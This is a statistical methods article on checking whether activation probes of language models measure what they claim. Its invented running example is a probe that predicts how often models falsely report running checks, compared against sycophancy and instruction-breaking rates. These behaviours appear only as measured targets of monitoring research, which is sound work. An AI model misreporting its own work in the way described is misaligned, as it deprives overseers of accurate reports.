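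The results were harder to interpret on their other task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, so the more flexible probe may have found grammatical information that the simplest one missed. But the flexible probe scored 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. In this control, a given word always pointed to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last, so the probe had only three rules to choose from. The selectivities of −0.7 here and 4.5 on part-of-speech tags may differ partly because one control was easier than the other. Comparing selectivity between probes or layers on one task is therefore safer than comparing it between tasks.

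### The argument from information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount that activations R reveal about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a bound closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train and shouldn't worry about whether it "just learned the task".

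The argument is valid for mutual information, but mutual information is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues prove that activations contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the original sentence does. If every word in every sentence also has unique activations, which they consider a mild assumption, the activations contain no less. By the same reasoning, activations contain complete information about Hewitt and Liang's random tags, since the activations determine the word and the word determines the tag. This is true of both ELMo layers, even though a linear probe predicted the random tags correctly 71.2% of the time on one and 65.2% on the other. The layers differ in how easily a limited probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that this needs a formal definition. Ease of extraction is also what matters to a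 team that wants to build a predictor of behaviour that takes little compute from a few dozen models.

Their alternative to random labels, a control function, is more useful than their objection. It keeps the real labels and removes information from the activations, for example by replacing them with one fixed vector per word. The difference in prediction error between the full activations and the control shows how much context adds to the word itself. In tests with the language model BERT, the full activations gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than the control in only five of eleven languages. Most of what a probe needs for that task is in the word alone. The invented team could do something similar by training a second predictor on only each model's family, then checking how much better the activations predict the behaviour.

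Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same mathematics. A probe's prediction error can be written as

error = H(T) − I(T; R) + shortfall

where the shortfall is the extra error from a probe that hasn't learned the true probabilities. A low error can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, which is the distinction Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed.

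Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that random labels and control functions are equivalent ways to choose a probe, but their evidence is weaker. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. Labels shuffled example by example meet this assumption, but a label fixed for each word depends on the activations whenever they reveal the word. In a comparison of over 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because correlations were just as low between accuracy and cross-entropy measurements of the same control. A more natural reading is that different ways of measuring would often lead to different choices of probe.

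### A probe that did well on random tags

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where selectivity gave the opposite result to another standard check, which compares a probe's performance on a pretrained model and on a copy with random weights. They trained a prefix, artificial tokens placed before the text, that made GPT-2 itself output the part of speech, instead of attaching a classifier to its activations. They compared this method with two ordinary probes on both versions of GPT-2. A good probe should do badly on the random copy, which has learned nothing about language.

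| Probe | Pretrained, real tags | Pretrained, random tags | Selectivity | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| One with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The prefix had the lowest selectivity of the three probes. But on a model with random weights, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the other two probes scored far higher, so by that test the prefix learned the least on its own.

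Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. All three probes did much worse on these tags when the network had random weights, and the prefix's score fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Success on the control therefore also depends on the representation, since each probe should have done about as well with either network if only the probe mattered.

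This is a good objection to using selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang's broader use of selectivity, because their comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on word identity being easier to read from one layer than another. The probe has to learn which random tag goes with each word, but the representation affects how easily the probe can recognise the word. The probe's contribution and the representation's are especially hard to separate with a trained prefix, because the prefix works by changing GPT-2's own computation.

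When a probe predicts behaviour rates, it may not matter whether its accuracy comes from the probe or the representation. If the probe can also predict random rates assigned to model families, when tested on held-out models, its correlation with the real rates could also come from recognising families. A team that finds this should test the probe on new families.

### Whole trajectories shuffled

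Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, adapted the control to sequences, in which the labels at successive positions depend on one another. Jiang trained small networks to track a changing quantity, such as the number of brackets still open at each point in a string, then tested whether linear probes could read that quantity from the activations. The bracket count starts low and changes by one at each step, so a probe could predict it better than chance using only the position in the string.

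For the control, Jiang gave each string the complete series of labels from another string. This kept the frequency of each label at each position and the step-by-step changes, but broke the link between the labels and the string's contents. Across ten shuffles and three trained copies of each network, the control probes did no better than predicting from position alone:

| Quantity tracked | Predicting from position alone | Control probes, average accuracy | Real probes |
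|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the count of 1s so far is odd | 50.0% | 49.8% to 50.2% | 99.97% to 100% |
| Number of open brackets | 24.2% | 24.2% to 24.3% | 100% |
| Result of a series of reorderings of three items | 17.7% | 17.5% to 17.9% | 93.8% or higher |

The bracket results show why the comparison has to include position. Guessing evenly among the eleven possible counts would be right 9% of the time, compared with 24% for guessing from position.

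Jiang says the test follows Hewitt and Liang, but it is closer to a shuffle of whole groups. Each string is entirely in the training set or the test set, so a probe can't recognise a test string and recall its series of labels. The control rules out position and label frequency as explanations for the real probes' success, but it would not expose a probe that relied on memorised groups.

### What random labels cannot detect

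Another of Jiang's experiments used probes to predict the type of the innermost bracket still open. A predictor given only the count of each symbol so far was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a probe could do well by reading these counts instead of the order of the brackets. A random-label control would not expose this, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the counts as well as with the order. A probe that read only counts would also fall to chance on the control and appear selective. Jiang therefore tested on strings matched for their counts, where the counts alone gave exactly 50% accuracy.

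The same limit applies to behaviour. Random rates have no systematic connection to anything a model does, so they can show that a probe memorises groups but not that it detects the wrong real property. If the invented probe detected a general tendency to misbehave, its correlation with random rates would still average about zero on families it has never seen, and its selectivity would be close to the full 0.62. It could have the same selectivity even if it predicted sycophancy just as well as false reporting. To test whether the probe is specific to false reporting, the team has to replace the random rates with the measured rates of a different behaviour.

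## Comparing the target with another behaviour's rates

The invented team already has such rates, because it recorded sycophancy in the same outputs as false reporting. The control-task test compares the probe's correlation with the target behaviour's rates to its correlation with a control behaviour's rates on the same units. The null hypothesis is that the two true correlations are equal, which would mean the probe tracks sycophancy as closely as it tracks false reporting. Selectivity is now the correlation with false reporting minus the correlation with sycophancy, 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27, and the team needs to know whether a gap that large could easily arise by chance.

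Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. For example, a depression questionnaire should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety, even though many people have both. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a test for algorithms that inform decisions such as law school admissions.

### Freezing the probe or refitting it

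A researcher can use the control's rates in two ways. In the frozen design, the probe keeps the weights it learned for the target, and the researcher correlates its scores with the control's rates. The team's figure of 0.35 comes from this design. In the refitted design, the researcher trains a new probe on the control's rates, using the same activations and settings, and compares how well each probe predicts the behaviour it was trained on in held-out units.

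The frozen design tests what the existing probe tracks. The refitted design trains a new probe, so it tests what the activations contain. If a new probe trained on sycophancy reached a correlation of 0.70 on held-out models, the activations would contain plenty of information about sycophancy, but the false-reporting probe might use none of it. A poor result for the new probe wouldn't rule out that the false-reporting probe tracks sycophancy, because training on a few noisy sycophancy rates can fail in either case.

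Some recent studies refit their probes to real outcomes, rather than to random tags as Hewitt and Liang did. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model that answers questions about videos has seen enough evidence to answer. It also decodes the answer letter, the question type and other properties from the same activations. This shows what else a linear probe can find there, but not whether the original probe responds to any of those properties.

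*Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (2026) fits probes to a language model's activations to predict readers' neural responses to words. Predictions from probes fitted to one person had a correlation of 0.183 with that person's responses, compared with 0.020 for a probe fitted to the whole group. When the researchers refitted both kinds of probe to predict how many times a reader's eyes settled on a word, the advantage of the personal probes fell from 0.163 to 0.004 (p = 0.36). Fitting a probe to one person therefore doesn't produce an advantage on every outcome. But the original probes could still be tracking eye movements, because the researchers tested new probes instead of the original ones.

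The invented team's claim concerns one particular probe, so it needs the frozen design.

### The control correlation to expect

A probe specific to false reporting will still correlate with sycophancy to some extent, because models that report falsely also tend to be sycophantic. Even a perfect probe, whose scores matched the false-reporting rates exactly, would have a correlation of 0.50 with the sycophancy rates.

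We can work out what to expect of an imperfect probe. Rescale the probe scores P, the target rates T and the control rates C so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The best straight-line prediction of C from T is then r_TC × T, so

C = r_TC × T + e

where e is the part of the sycophancy rate that false reporting doesn't predict. The correlation between P and C is the average of their product, which gives

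r_PC = r_TC × r_PT + average of (P × e)

If the probe is related to sycophancy only through false reporting, the last term is zero. The expected control correlation is then the product of the other two correlations:

r_PT × r_TC = 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

The observed value of 0.35 is close to the product, 0.31. Given the other two correlations, r_PC could have been anywhere from −0.37 to 0.99, according to a formula in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García-Pérez, 2024). The product is the midpoint of that range.

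A correlation of zero between the probe's scores and sycophancy would be odd. Among models with similar rates of false reporting, the probe would have to give lower scores to the more sycophantic ones, which would mean that it responds to sycophancy in reverse. However, a match with the product rule doesn't prove that the probe is specific, since a single general signal behind all three columns could produce the same correlations.

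### Why two separate p-values are not a comparison

In the shuffle tests, the probe's correlation with false reporting had a p-value of 0.0012, and its correlation with sycophancy had a p-value of 0.093. These p-values don't justify the claim that the probe predicts false reporting but not sycophancy, because each tests one correlation against zero and neither tests the difference between the two. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists this inference as a mistake. With 24 models, the 5% limit is about 0.40, so a probe with correlations of 0.41 and 0.39 would appear to predict one behaviour and not the other.

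The mistake is easy to make with a probe that has no selectivity. If its true correlation with both behaviours is 0.40, each correlation has about an even chance of being significant in a study of 24 models. The two results tend to agree because the behaviours are related, but in about 18% of studies only the correlation with the target will be significant.

García-Pérez found the same pattern in published research on finger lengths. In a study of 73 programming students, the ratio of index to ring finger length correlated significantly with course grades for the right hand (−0.22) but not for the left (−0.13). A direct test of the difference between the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.46. In a study of 112 children, the ratio's correlation with a measure of attention was significant for the right hand (0.209) but not for the left (0.086), and the test of the difference gave a p-value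 of 0.33.

### Testing the gap

A label shuffle can't test whether the two correlations are equal. Shuffling the rates makes both true correlations zero, but the null hypothesis also covers cases where both are, for example, 0.5. The textbook test for correlations from two separate groups doesn't apply either, because the team's two correlations use the same models and probe scores, so their chance errors are related.

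The usual solution is a test that Evan Williams published in 1959 and James Steiger recommended to psychologists in 1980. For n units,

t = (r_PT − r_PC) × √{ (n − 1)(1 + r_TC) / [ 2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_TC)³ ] }

where r̄ is the average of r_PT and r_PC, and

D = 1 − r_PT² − r_PC² − r_TC² + 2 × r_PT × r_PC × r_TC

If the true correlations are equal and the data follow a bell curve, t approximately follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For the invented team,

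D = 1 − 0.384 − 0.123 − 0.250 + 0.217 = 0.460

t = 0.27 × √(34.5 / 1.037) = 1.56

With 21 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.13. If the team had decided in advance to test only whether the probe tracks false reporting better, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.07. Neither test rejects equal correlations at the 5% level.

With only 24 models, even a specific probe would often fail this test. To reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the control correlation would have to be 0.26 or lower, which is less than the 0.31 that the product rule predicts for a specific probe. If the true correlations were 0.62 and 0.31, the test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time, and the team would need about 55 models to detect it 80% of the time.

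Williams's test corrects an older one by Harold Hotelling, which lacks the term r̄²(1 − r_TC)³. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, use an extreme example to show why the older test fails. Suppose a score is the sum of two unrelated rates that vary equally, so its true correlation with each is 0.71. Hotelling's test will almost always find a difference between the two correlations, because D is zero and without the extra term the formula divides by zero. Hotelling's test treats the two sets of rates as fixed numbers, so its null hypothesis differs from the one researchers usually have in mind.

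Williams's test also carries Steiger's name, although he preferred a test based on the normal distribution. MRC CBU's *Comparing pairs of correlations*, a guide from a brain research unit in Cambridge, notes this preference. Meng and colleagues offer a simple test of that kind, which gives the invented team z = 1.49 and a p-value of 0.14. Using it instead of Williams's test makes little difference here. Free software for these comparisons includes Personality Project's *r.test* and *cocor*, which can also test whether the gap exceeds a minimum the researcher cares about.

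García-Pérez compared ten tests of this kind on 500,000 simulated datasets per setting. With bell-shaped data, five were acceptable, and Williams's test stayed closest to the intended 5% error rate. Its error rate was far from 5% when the data were strongly lopsided, as the rates of rare behaviours often are, and larger samples made this worse. García-Pérez doesn't recommend the robust alternatives in general, because they do worse than Williams's test on bell-shaped data.

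The test result also depends on the signs of the correlations. One table in the study of children gives the left-hand correlation as −0.086 instead of 0.086. With that sign, the p-value for the difference would be 0.019 instead of 0.33, although the left hand would predict attention equally well. A researcher who wants to compare how strongly a probe predicts two behaviours, regardless of direction, can reverse the sign of one set of rates before running the test. García-Pérez advises choosing between the two versions on theoretical or practical grounds before seeing the results.

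### Resampling the models

A bootstrap over units is an alternative that doesn't assume bell-shaped data. It estimates how much the gap would vary if the team repeated the study with new models.

1. Draw 24 models at random from the original 24, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep each model's probe score, target rate and control rate together.
3. Recompute both correlations and the gap between them.
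4. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

For the invented models, the bootstrap range is about −0.08 to 0.62. It includes zero, so the correlations could be equal, which is consistent with the result of Williams's test. The range is more informative than the p-value because it shows that the probe could be anywhere from slightly worse to far better at predicting false reporting than at predicting sycophancy.

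Keeping each model's three numbers together preserves the relations among them, which the test depends on. If the models belong to families, the team should resample whole families, though four families are too few for a reliable range. Even with unrelated models, bootstrap ranges from a sample of 24 tend to be a little too narrow. The team should also plot the data, because a single model with an unusually high sycophancy rate could shift the gap substantially in either direction.

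### Holding sycophancy constant

Partial correlation is another way to bring in the control. It measures how closely the probe scores and the false-reporting rates are related after removing what a straight-line prediction from sycophancy accounts for in each:

r_PT·C = (r_PT − r_PC × r_TC) / √[(1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_TC²)]

For the team, this is (0.62 − 0.175)/0.811, or 0.55, with a p-value of about 0.007. Among models with similar rates of sycophancy, those with higher probe scores tend to report falsely more often. This suggests that the probe helps predict false reporting beyond what the sycophancy rate alone can predict.

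This p-value is much smaller than the 0.13 from Williams's test because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The partial correlation tests whether the probe still correlates with false reporting after controlling for sycophancy. Williams's test compares the probe's correlations with the two behaviours. If all three correlations were 0.50, the probe would have no selectivity, but its partial correlation with the target would still be (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.33. With enough models this would be highly significant, so a significant partial correlation doesn't establish that a probe is specific.

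Swapping the two behaviours in the formula gives a test of the product rule. The partial correlation between the probe and sycophancy, holding false reporting constant, is zero exactly when r_PC equals r_PT × r_TC. For the team it is (0.35 − 0.31)/0.679, or 0.06, with a p-value of about 0.8. This gives no evidence that the probe tracks sycophancy independently of false reporting. But with 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.36 to 0.46, so a substantial relation is still possible.

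### When the control is rare

All these calculations treat the measured rates as the models' true rates, but each rate comes from only 50 outputs, and the resulting sampling noise affects some behaviours more than others.

For a model whose true rate is p, the rate measured from k outputs has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/k. If the true rates have mean m and variance V across models, the average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − V. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from real differences between models, so

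reliability = V / { V + [m(1 − m) − V]/k }

Noise adds spread to the measured rates that is unrelated to the probe scores, so the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the rates' reliability. The table shows this effect for a probe that tracks a common target and a rare control equally well.

| | Common target | Rare control |
|---|---|---|
| Average true rate | 0.40 | 0.03 |
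| Standard deviation of true rates | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Average sampling variance with 50 outputs | 0.0040 | 0.00056 |
| Reliability | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe's correlation with true rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probe's expected correlation with measured rates | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The gap of 0.10 comes entirely from measuring the control less well, so it isn't evidence of selectivity. Adding more models wouldn't help, because the gap would stay the same and, with enough models, Williams's test would detect it almost every time, making the probe appear selective.

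The standard correction, which goes back to Charles Spearman, divides each measured correlation by the square root of the reliability of the measured rates. Here it gives 0.57/√0.91 and 0.47/√0.61, both 0.60. The team can estimate the reliability from its own data. It first estimates each model's sampling variance as y(1 − y)/(k − 1), where y is the model's measured rate. It then subtracts the average of these estimates from the variance of the measured rates, and divides the result by that same variance. Noise in the probe scores doesn't need correcting for this comparison, because it lowers both correlations by the same proportion.

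The correction removes the bias but magnifies the chance error in a correlation along with the correlation itself, and can even produce values above 1. The reliability estimate is also imprecise for a rare behaviour, which most of the 24 models would show in no more than three of their 50 outputs. Williams's test doesn't account for these extra sources of error, so a team that uses corrected correlations should bootstrap the whole calculation, estimating the reliability again in each resample. The correction also doesn't fix mistakes in labelling outputs. If the grader consistently misses sycophancy in one model's style of writing, sampling more outputs or correcting for sampling noise won't help.

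It is better to collect enough outputs to measure both behaviours equally reliably. The rare control would need about 310 outputs per model, instead of 50, to reach a reliability of 0.91. If generating that many isn't practical, the team can recompute the target rates from eight randomly chosen outputs per model, which lowers their reliability to 0.61, the same as the control's. Any gap that remains can't be due to a difference in sampling noise. The team can average the results over several random sets of eight so that the gap doesn't depend on one draw.

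Noise in the target also affects the product rule. It lowers both r_PT and r_TC, so their product is too low by a factor equal to the target's reliability. Noise in the control cancels out because it lowers r_PC and r_TC by the same proportion. If the team's false-reporting rates have a reliability of 0.91, a specific probe should have a control correlation of 0.31/0.91, or 0.34, which is close to the 0.35 the team observed.

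This assumes that sampling errors in the two rates are unrelated. The team measured both behaviours on the same outputs, so if false reports and sycophancy tend to occur in the same output, a sample with many of one will contain many of the other. That would raise r_TC above its proper value. The team can avoid this by measuring each behaviour on a separate set of outputs.

### Noise and partial correlation

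An unreliable control is especially damaging to partial correlations because adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of the confounding. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 days. Both rise in hot weather, so they have a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still highly significant. A spurious relation appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

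*Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* reproduces a formula for the size of the problem. If the control has reliability ρ and the other correlations are those with its true rate, then

r_PT·C = (r_PT − ρ × r_PC × r_TC) / √[(1 − ρ × r_PC²)(1 − ρ × r_TC²)]

Suppose a probe detects only sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.70, and sycophancy has a correlation of 0.70 with false reporting. The probe then has a correlation of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 with false reporting. Adjusting for the true sycophancy rates would correctly reduce this to a partial correlation of zero. Adjusting for measured rates with a reliability of 0.61 would leave a partial correlation of 0.27, and the probe would wrongly appear to predict false reporting independently of sycophancy.

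A partial correlation of 0.27 isn't significant with 24 models, but it would be highly significant with 1,000 prompts. Westfall and Yarkoni show that false positives of this kind become more common as samples grow, because a larger study is more likely to detect the relation that the faulty adjustment left behind. In one of their settings, with 3,000 observations and true correlations of 0.3, false positives occurred 16% of the time when reliability was 0.8 and 48% of the time when it was 0.4. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error and the relations between the true quantities together.

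### Comparing prediction losses

The methods above compare correlations. Coston instead compares prediction losses, which measure how far an algorithm's predictions are from what happened. The test is for fixed algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes, so it follows the frozen design.

Coston starts from the fact that people often can't observe what they want to predict. A law school wants to know which applicants will thrive, but it has to make do with outcomes such as grades. These are permissible proxies, meaning acceptable stand-ins for the true target. An impermissible proxy is something the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race, or a condition other than the one a medical test is for. It plays the part of the control behaviour. Coston then defines two possibilities:

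- Loss discriminance holds if the algorithm's expected loss is higher for the impermissible proxy than for every permissible one.
- Loss indiscriminance holds if the expected loss for the impermissible proxy is no higher than for at least one permissible one.

Like the product rule, this standard allows the algorithm to predict the impermissible proxy to some extent. If race and academic success are related in the data, a valid predictor of success will also partly predict race. The algorithm fails only if it predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as it predicts a permissible one.

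With one permissible proxy, the procedure is as follows.

1. Set aside some cases for calibration. On these, fit a logistic regression for each outcome that converts the algorithm's score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling.
2. On the remaining cases, compute the loss for each outcome. Log loss, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
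3. For each case, subtract the permissible proxy's loss from the impermissible proxy's loss.
4. Test whether these differences tend to be positive, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with the ranks of the differences and their signs.
5. If the one-sided p-value is at or below the chosen threshold, return "discriminant". Otherwise, return "indiscriminant".

With several permissible proxies, Coston ranks the losses within each case from lowest to highest and averages the impermissible proxy's ranks. The p-value comes from shuffling the losses among the outcomes within each case, with the usual added 1. This version tests a weaker condition than the definition requires. With three permissible proxies, the expected average rank under the null hypothesis is 2.5. An impermissible proxy that ranked third of four in every case would average 3 and pass, even though the algorithm predicted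 one permissible proxy worse.

Coston applied the test to data on law school applicants. A logistic regression used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones were gender and race (white or non-white). Gender was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%, with a p-value close to 0. Race was the best-predicted for 91% and the worst for 5%, with a p-value close to 1. The test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. It also did not establish it for race in a second model, whose training had discouraged the encoding of race.

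Without calibration by Platt scaling, both models would have passed the comparison with race. About half of the students had above-median grades, but 93% were white, so predictions centred on 50% were poor guesses about race whatever information they contained.

However, calibration doesn't make outcomes with different base rates comparable. After calibration, an algorithm that knows nothing about a student can still give a 93% probability that the student is white, and its loss will be very small in the 93% of cases where that is true. It can't do this for an outcome with a base rate near 50%. The same problem appears in another of Coston's checks, where only about 8% of applicants were in the highest income category. The model was barely better than guessing at identifying them, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for final grades. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades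 in 92% of cases, and the test returned "indiscriminant".

AUROC doesn't depend on base rates in this way, and it supports the concern about race in the first model. That model scored 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible proxies. The evidence against the second model is much weaker. It scored 0.64 for race and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the proxies, so its p-value near 1 is probably due largely to the base rate.

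The same problem would arise with behaviour rates. If a researcher recalibrates a probe's scores with the best straight line, the average squared error is (1 − r²) times the variance of the measured rates. For the common target and rare control in the table above, this gives 0.030 and 0.0011. The probe would seem to predict the rare control about 26 times better, but only because rates that are all close to zero vary little. Dividing each error by the variance of the rates solves this, but it leaves 1 − r², so the researcher is comparing correlations again.

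Coston's procedure is better suited to individual prompts than to whole models, because it needs enough cases to set some aside for calibration. The hypothetical team can't use its 1,200 outputs as separate cases, since all 50 outputs from a model share one probe score.

### What an inconclusive result means

Coston treats "indiscriminant" as an inconclusive result. The test limits how often an invalid algorithm will pass, but not how often a valid one will fail to pass. An algorithm may get this result because it predicts the wrong thing, or because the sample is too small to show that it doesn't. Coston warns that even if invalid algorithms nearly always get an inconclusive result, it doesn't follow that an algorithm with that result is probably invalid.

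Coston also tested whether COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race. The p-value was 0.0255. Because Coston was running two tests, the correction for multiple testing set the threshold at 0.025, so the result was inconclusive by 0.0005.

The invented team's p-value of 0.13 is inconclusive in the same sense. It doesn't establish whether the probe is specific to false reporting or only detects bad behaviour in general. Coston first recommends collecting more evaluation data, which for the team means more models. If a large sample is still inconclusive, Coston advises reconsidering what the algorithm is meant to predict and which outcome it learned from, and warns against changing models or outcomes until one combination passes.

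## Choosing a control behaviour and ruling out a general signal

Testing more models would show the team whether the gap of 0.27 between its two correlations is due to chance, but not what causes it. A probe that detects only a general tendency to misbehave will correlate more strongly with false reporting than with sycophancy if false reporting depends more on that tendency. The choice of control behaviour determines whether the comparison can identify such a probe.

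A useful control meets three conditions:

- It depends on the same nuisance causes as the target. A nuisance cause is anything, other than what the probe claims to read, that could make the probe's scores correlate with the target's rates. Examples include model family, capability and prompt format.
- It does not depend on the mechanism the probe claims to read.
- Its rate varies enough between units, and the team measures it accurately enough, for a probe to be able to predict it.

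The team has to state what it claims the probe detects before it can apply these conditions. If the claim is that the probe detects knowingly false statements, sycophancy may be a poor control, because a model that endorses a user's mistake may also know that the user is wrong. A high correlation with sycophancy would then support the claim. If the claim is that the probe detects only invented checks, the same correlation would count against it.

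### Hospital admissions before the flu season

Epidemiologists often need to separate the effect of a treatment from the effects of other differences between the people who get it and those who don't. For example, older people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to be admitted to hospital during the flu season, but they may already have been healthier. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that checked for this by looking at admissions before the season. The association between vaccination and admissions was virtually the same then as during the season. A vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so much of the apparent benefit probably came from differences in health.

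Admissions before the season are a negative control outcome, one that the treatment can't affect but the suspected bias can. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in *Negative Controls* (2010). They took the idea from laboratory experiments, in which researchers repeat a procedure without its key ingredient to see whether the result still appears.

The control works only if the bias would affect it too. Poor health leads to hospital admissions all year round, so a difference in health should be visible before the season. Other controls are harder to justify. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2021) mentions a comparison of two anti-clotting drugs that used ingrown nails as a negative control. Neither drug should affect nails. But if patients with worse heart disease tended to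 get one of the drugs, the control would reveal this only if ingrown nails were also related to heart disease.

Researchers usually can't test whether a control shares the bias, because the bias they worry about comes from causes they haven't measured. They have to argue that the control shares it, but they rarely do. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which explained why their control should share the bias.

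A control may show no association even when there is bias, because the control behaviour is too rare for an association to be detected, it shares only some of the nuisance causes, or two biases cancel out. An association with the control may also come from a bias that doesn't affect the main result, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls*.

In epidemiology, a treatment should have no association with a valid negative control outcome unless there is bias. Control behaviours are different, because even a specific probe for false reporting should have a correlation of about 0.31 with sycophancy.

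### Controls that are too easy or too hard

Suppose the team used British spelling as its control. Spelling varies between models and is easy to measure, but it is almost unrelated to misbehaviour. Its rate might correlate at 0.09 with false reporting and 0.07 with the probe scores. Williams's test would then give a p-value of about 0.03 for the gap between 0.62 and 0.07, and the probe would appear selective. But a probe that detected only a general tendency to misbehave would pass this test just as easily.

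A control behaviour that nearly duplicates the target causes the opposite error. For example, claims to have read a file that the model never opened could have a correlation of 0.93 with false claims to have run a check. A probe that tracked only invented checks would then have an expected correlation of 0.62 × 0.93, or 0.58, with the control, which is 0.04 below its correlation with the target. The team would need about 360 models to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, so with 24 models a good probe would almost always fail.

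The control behaviour needs to share the suspected nuisance causes with the target behaviour but differ from it in other ways. Sycophancy is a reasonable candidate, but a single control isn't enough to rule out a general signal.

### One general factor fits all three correlations

Suppose each model has some overall tendency to misbehave, G, which nobody measures directly. False reporting and sycophancy both depend on G, and the probe detects G and nothing else about either behaviour. With every quantity rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the target rate T, the control rate C and the probe score P are

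T = aG + t

C = cG + u

P = pG + v

where t, u and v are unrelated to G and to one another. Statisticians call G a factor, and the numbers a and c are the loadings of the two behaviours, meaning their correlations with G. The number p is the probe's correlation with G. Since G is the only thing the three columns have in common, their correlations are

r_PT = p × a

r_PC = p × c

r_TC = a × c

A general probe's correlations are therefore proportional to the loadings. To find a, we multiply the first correlation by the third and divide by the second, which leaves a²:

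a² = r_PT × r_TC / r_PC = 0.62 × 0.50 / 0.35 = 0.886

This gives a loading of 0.94 for false reporting. The same method gives c = 0.53 for sycophancy and p = 0.66 for the probe. These values reproduce all three of the team's correlations to within rounding, even though the probe in this account contains no information specific to false reporting.

The gap between the two correlations is p × (a − c), or 0.66 × 0.41 = 0.27. It exists only because false reporting has the higher loading. With about 70 models, a gap of this size would be significant in Williams's test about 80% of the time, so a significant result wouldn't rule out a general signal.

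The partial correlation doesn't rule out a general signal either. With sycophancy held constant, the correlation between the probe and false reporting was 0.55, exactly as the one-factor account predicts. G accounts for only 28% (0.53²) of the variance in sycophancy, so adjusting for sycophancy removes only part of the general signal.

The good fit isn't evidence that the probe is general, because three unknown values can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The general-signal account fails only if one of the unknown values would have to exceed 1. For a, this happens when the control correlation is below r_PT × r_TC, or 0.31, which is the value expected from a specific probe. At exactly 0.31, a equals 1 and G is identical to the false-reporting rate, so a specific probe is a special case of the same equations.

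Sampling noise makes the two accounts even harder to separate. If the measured false-reporting rates have a reliability of 0.91, their correlation with the models' true rates is √0.91, or about 0.95. Their loading on G is almost the same, at 0.94, so G could be either a general tendency to misbehave or the true rate of false reporting.

A single control would be more informative if the team knew that its loading was at least as high as the target's. A purely general probe would then predict the control at least as well as the target, so a clear gap in favour of the target would show that the probe isn't purely general. But the team can't estimate the loadings without measuring more behaviours.

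### What a second control adds

Suppose the team also records how often each model breaks an explicit instruction. If the probe is purely general, its correlation with false reporting should be

predicted r_PT = r_P1 × r_T2 / r_12

where 1 is sycophancy and 2 is instruction-breaking. The loadings of the two controls cancel out, which leaves p × a. The team can also swap the controls and make a second prediction. The table shows two invented sets of results, both consistent with the three original correlations.

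| Correlation | If the probe is general | If the probe is specific |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting and sycophancy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False reporting and instruction-breaking | 0.71 | 0.53 |
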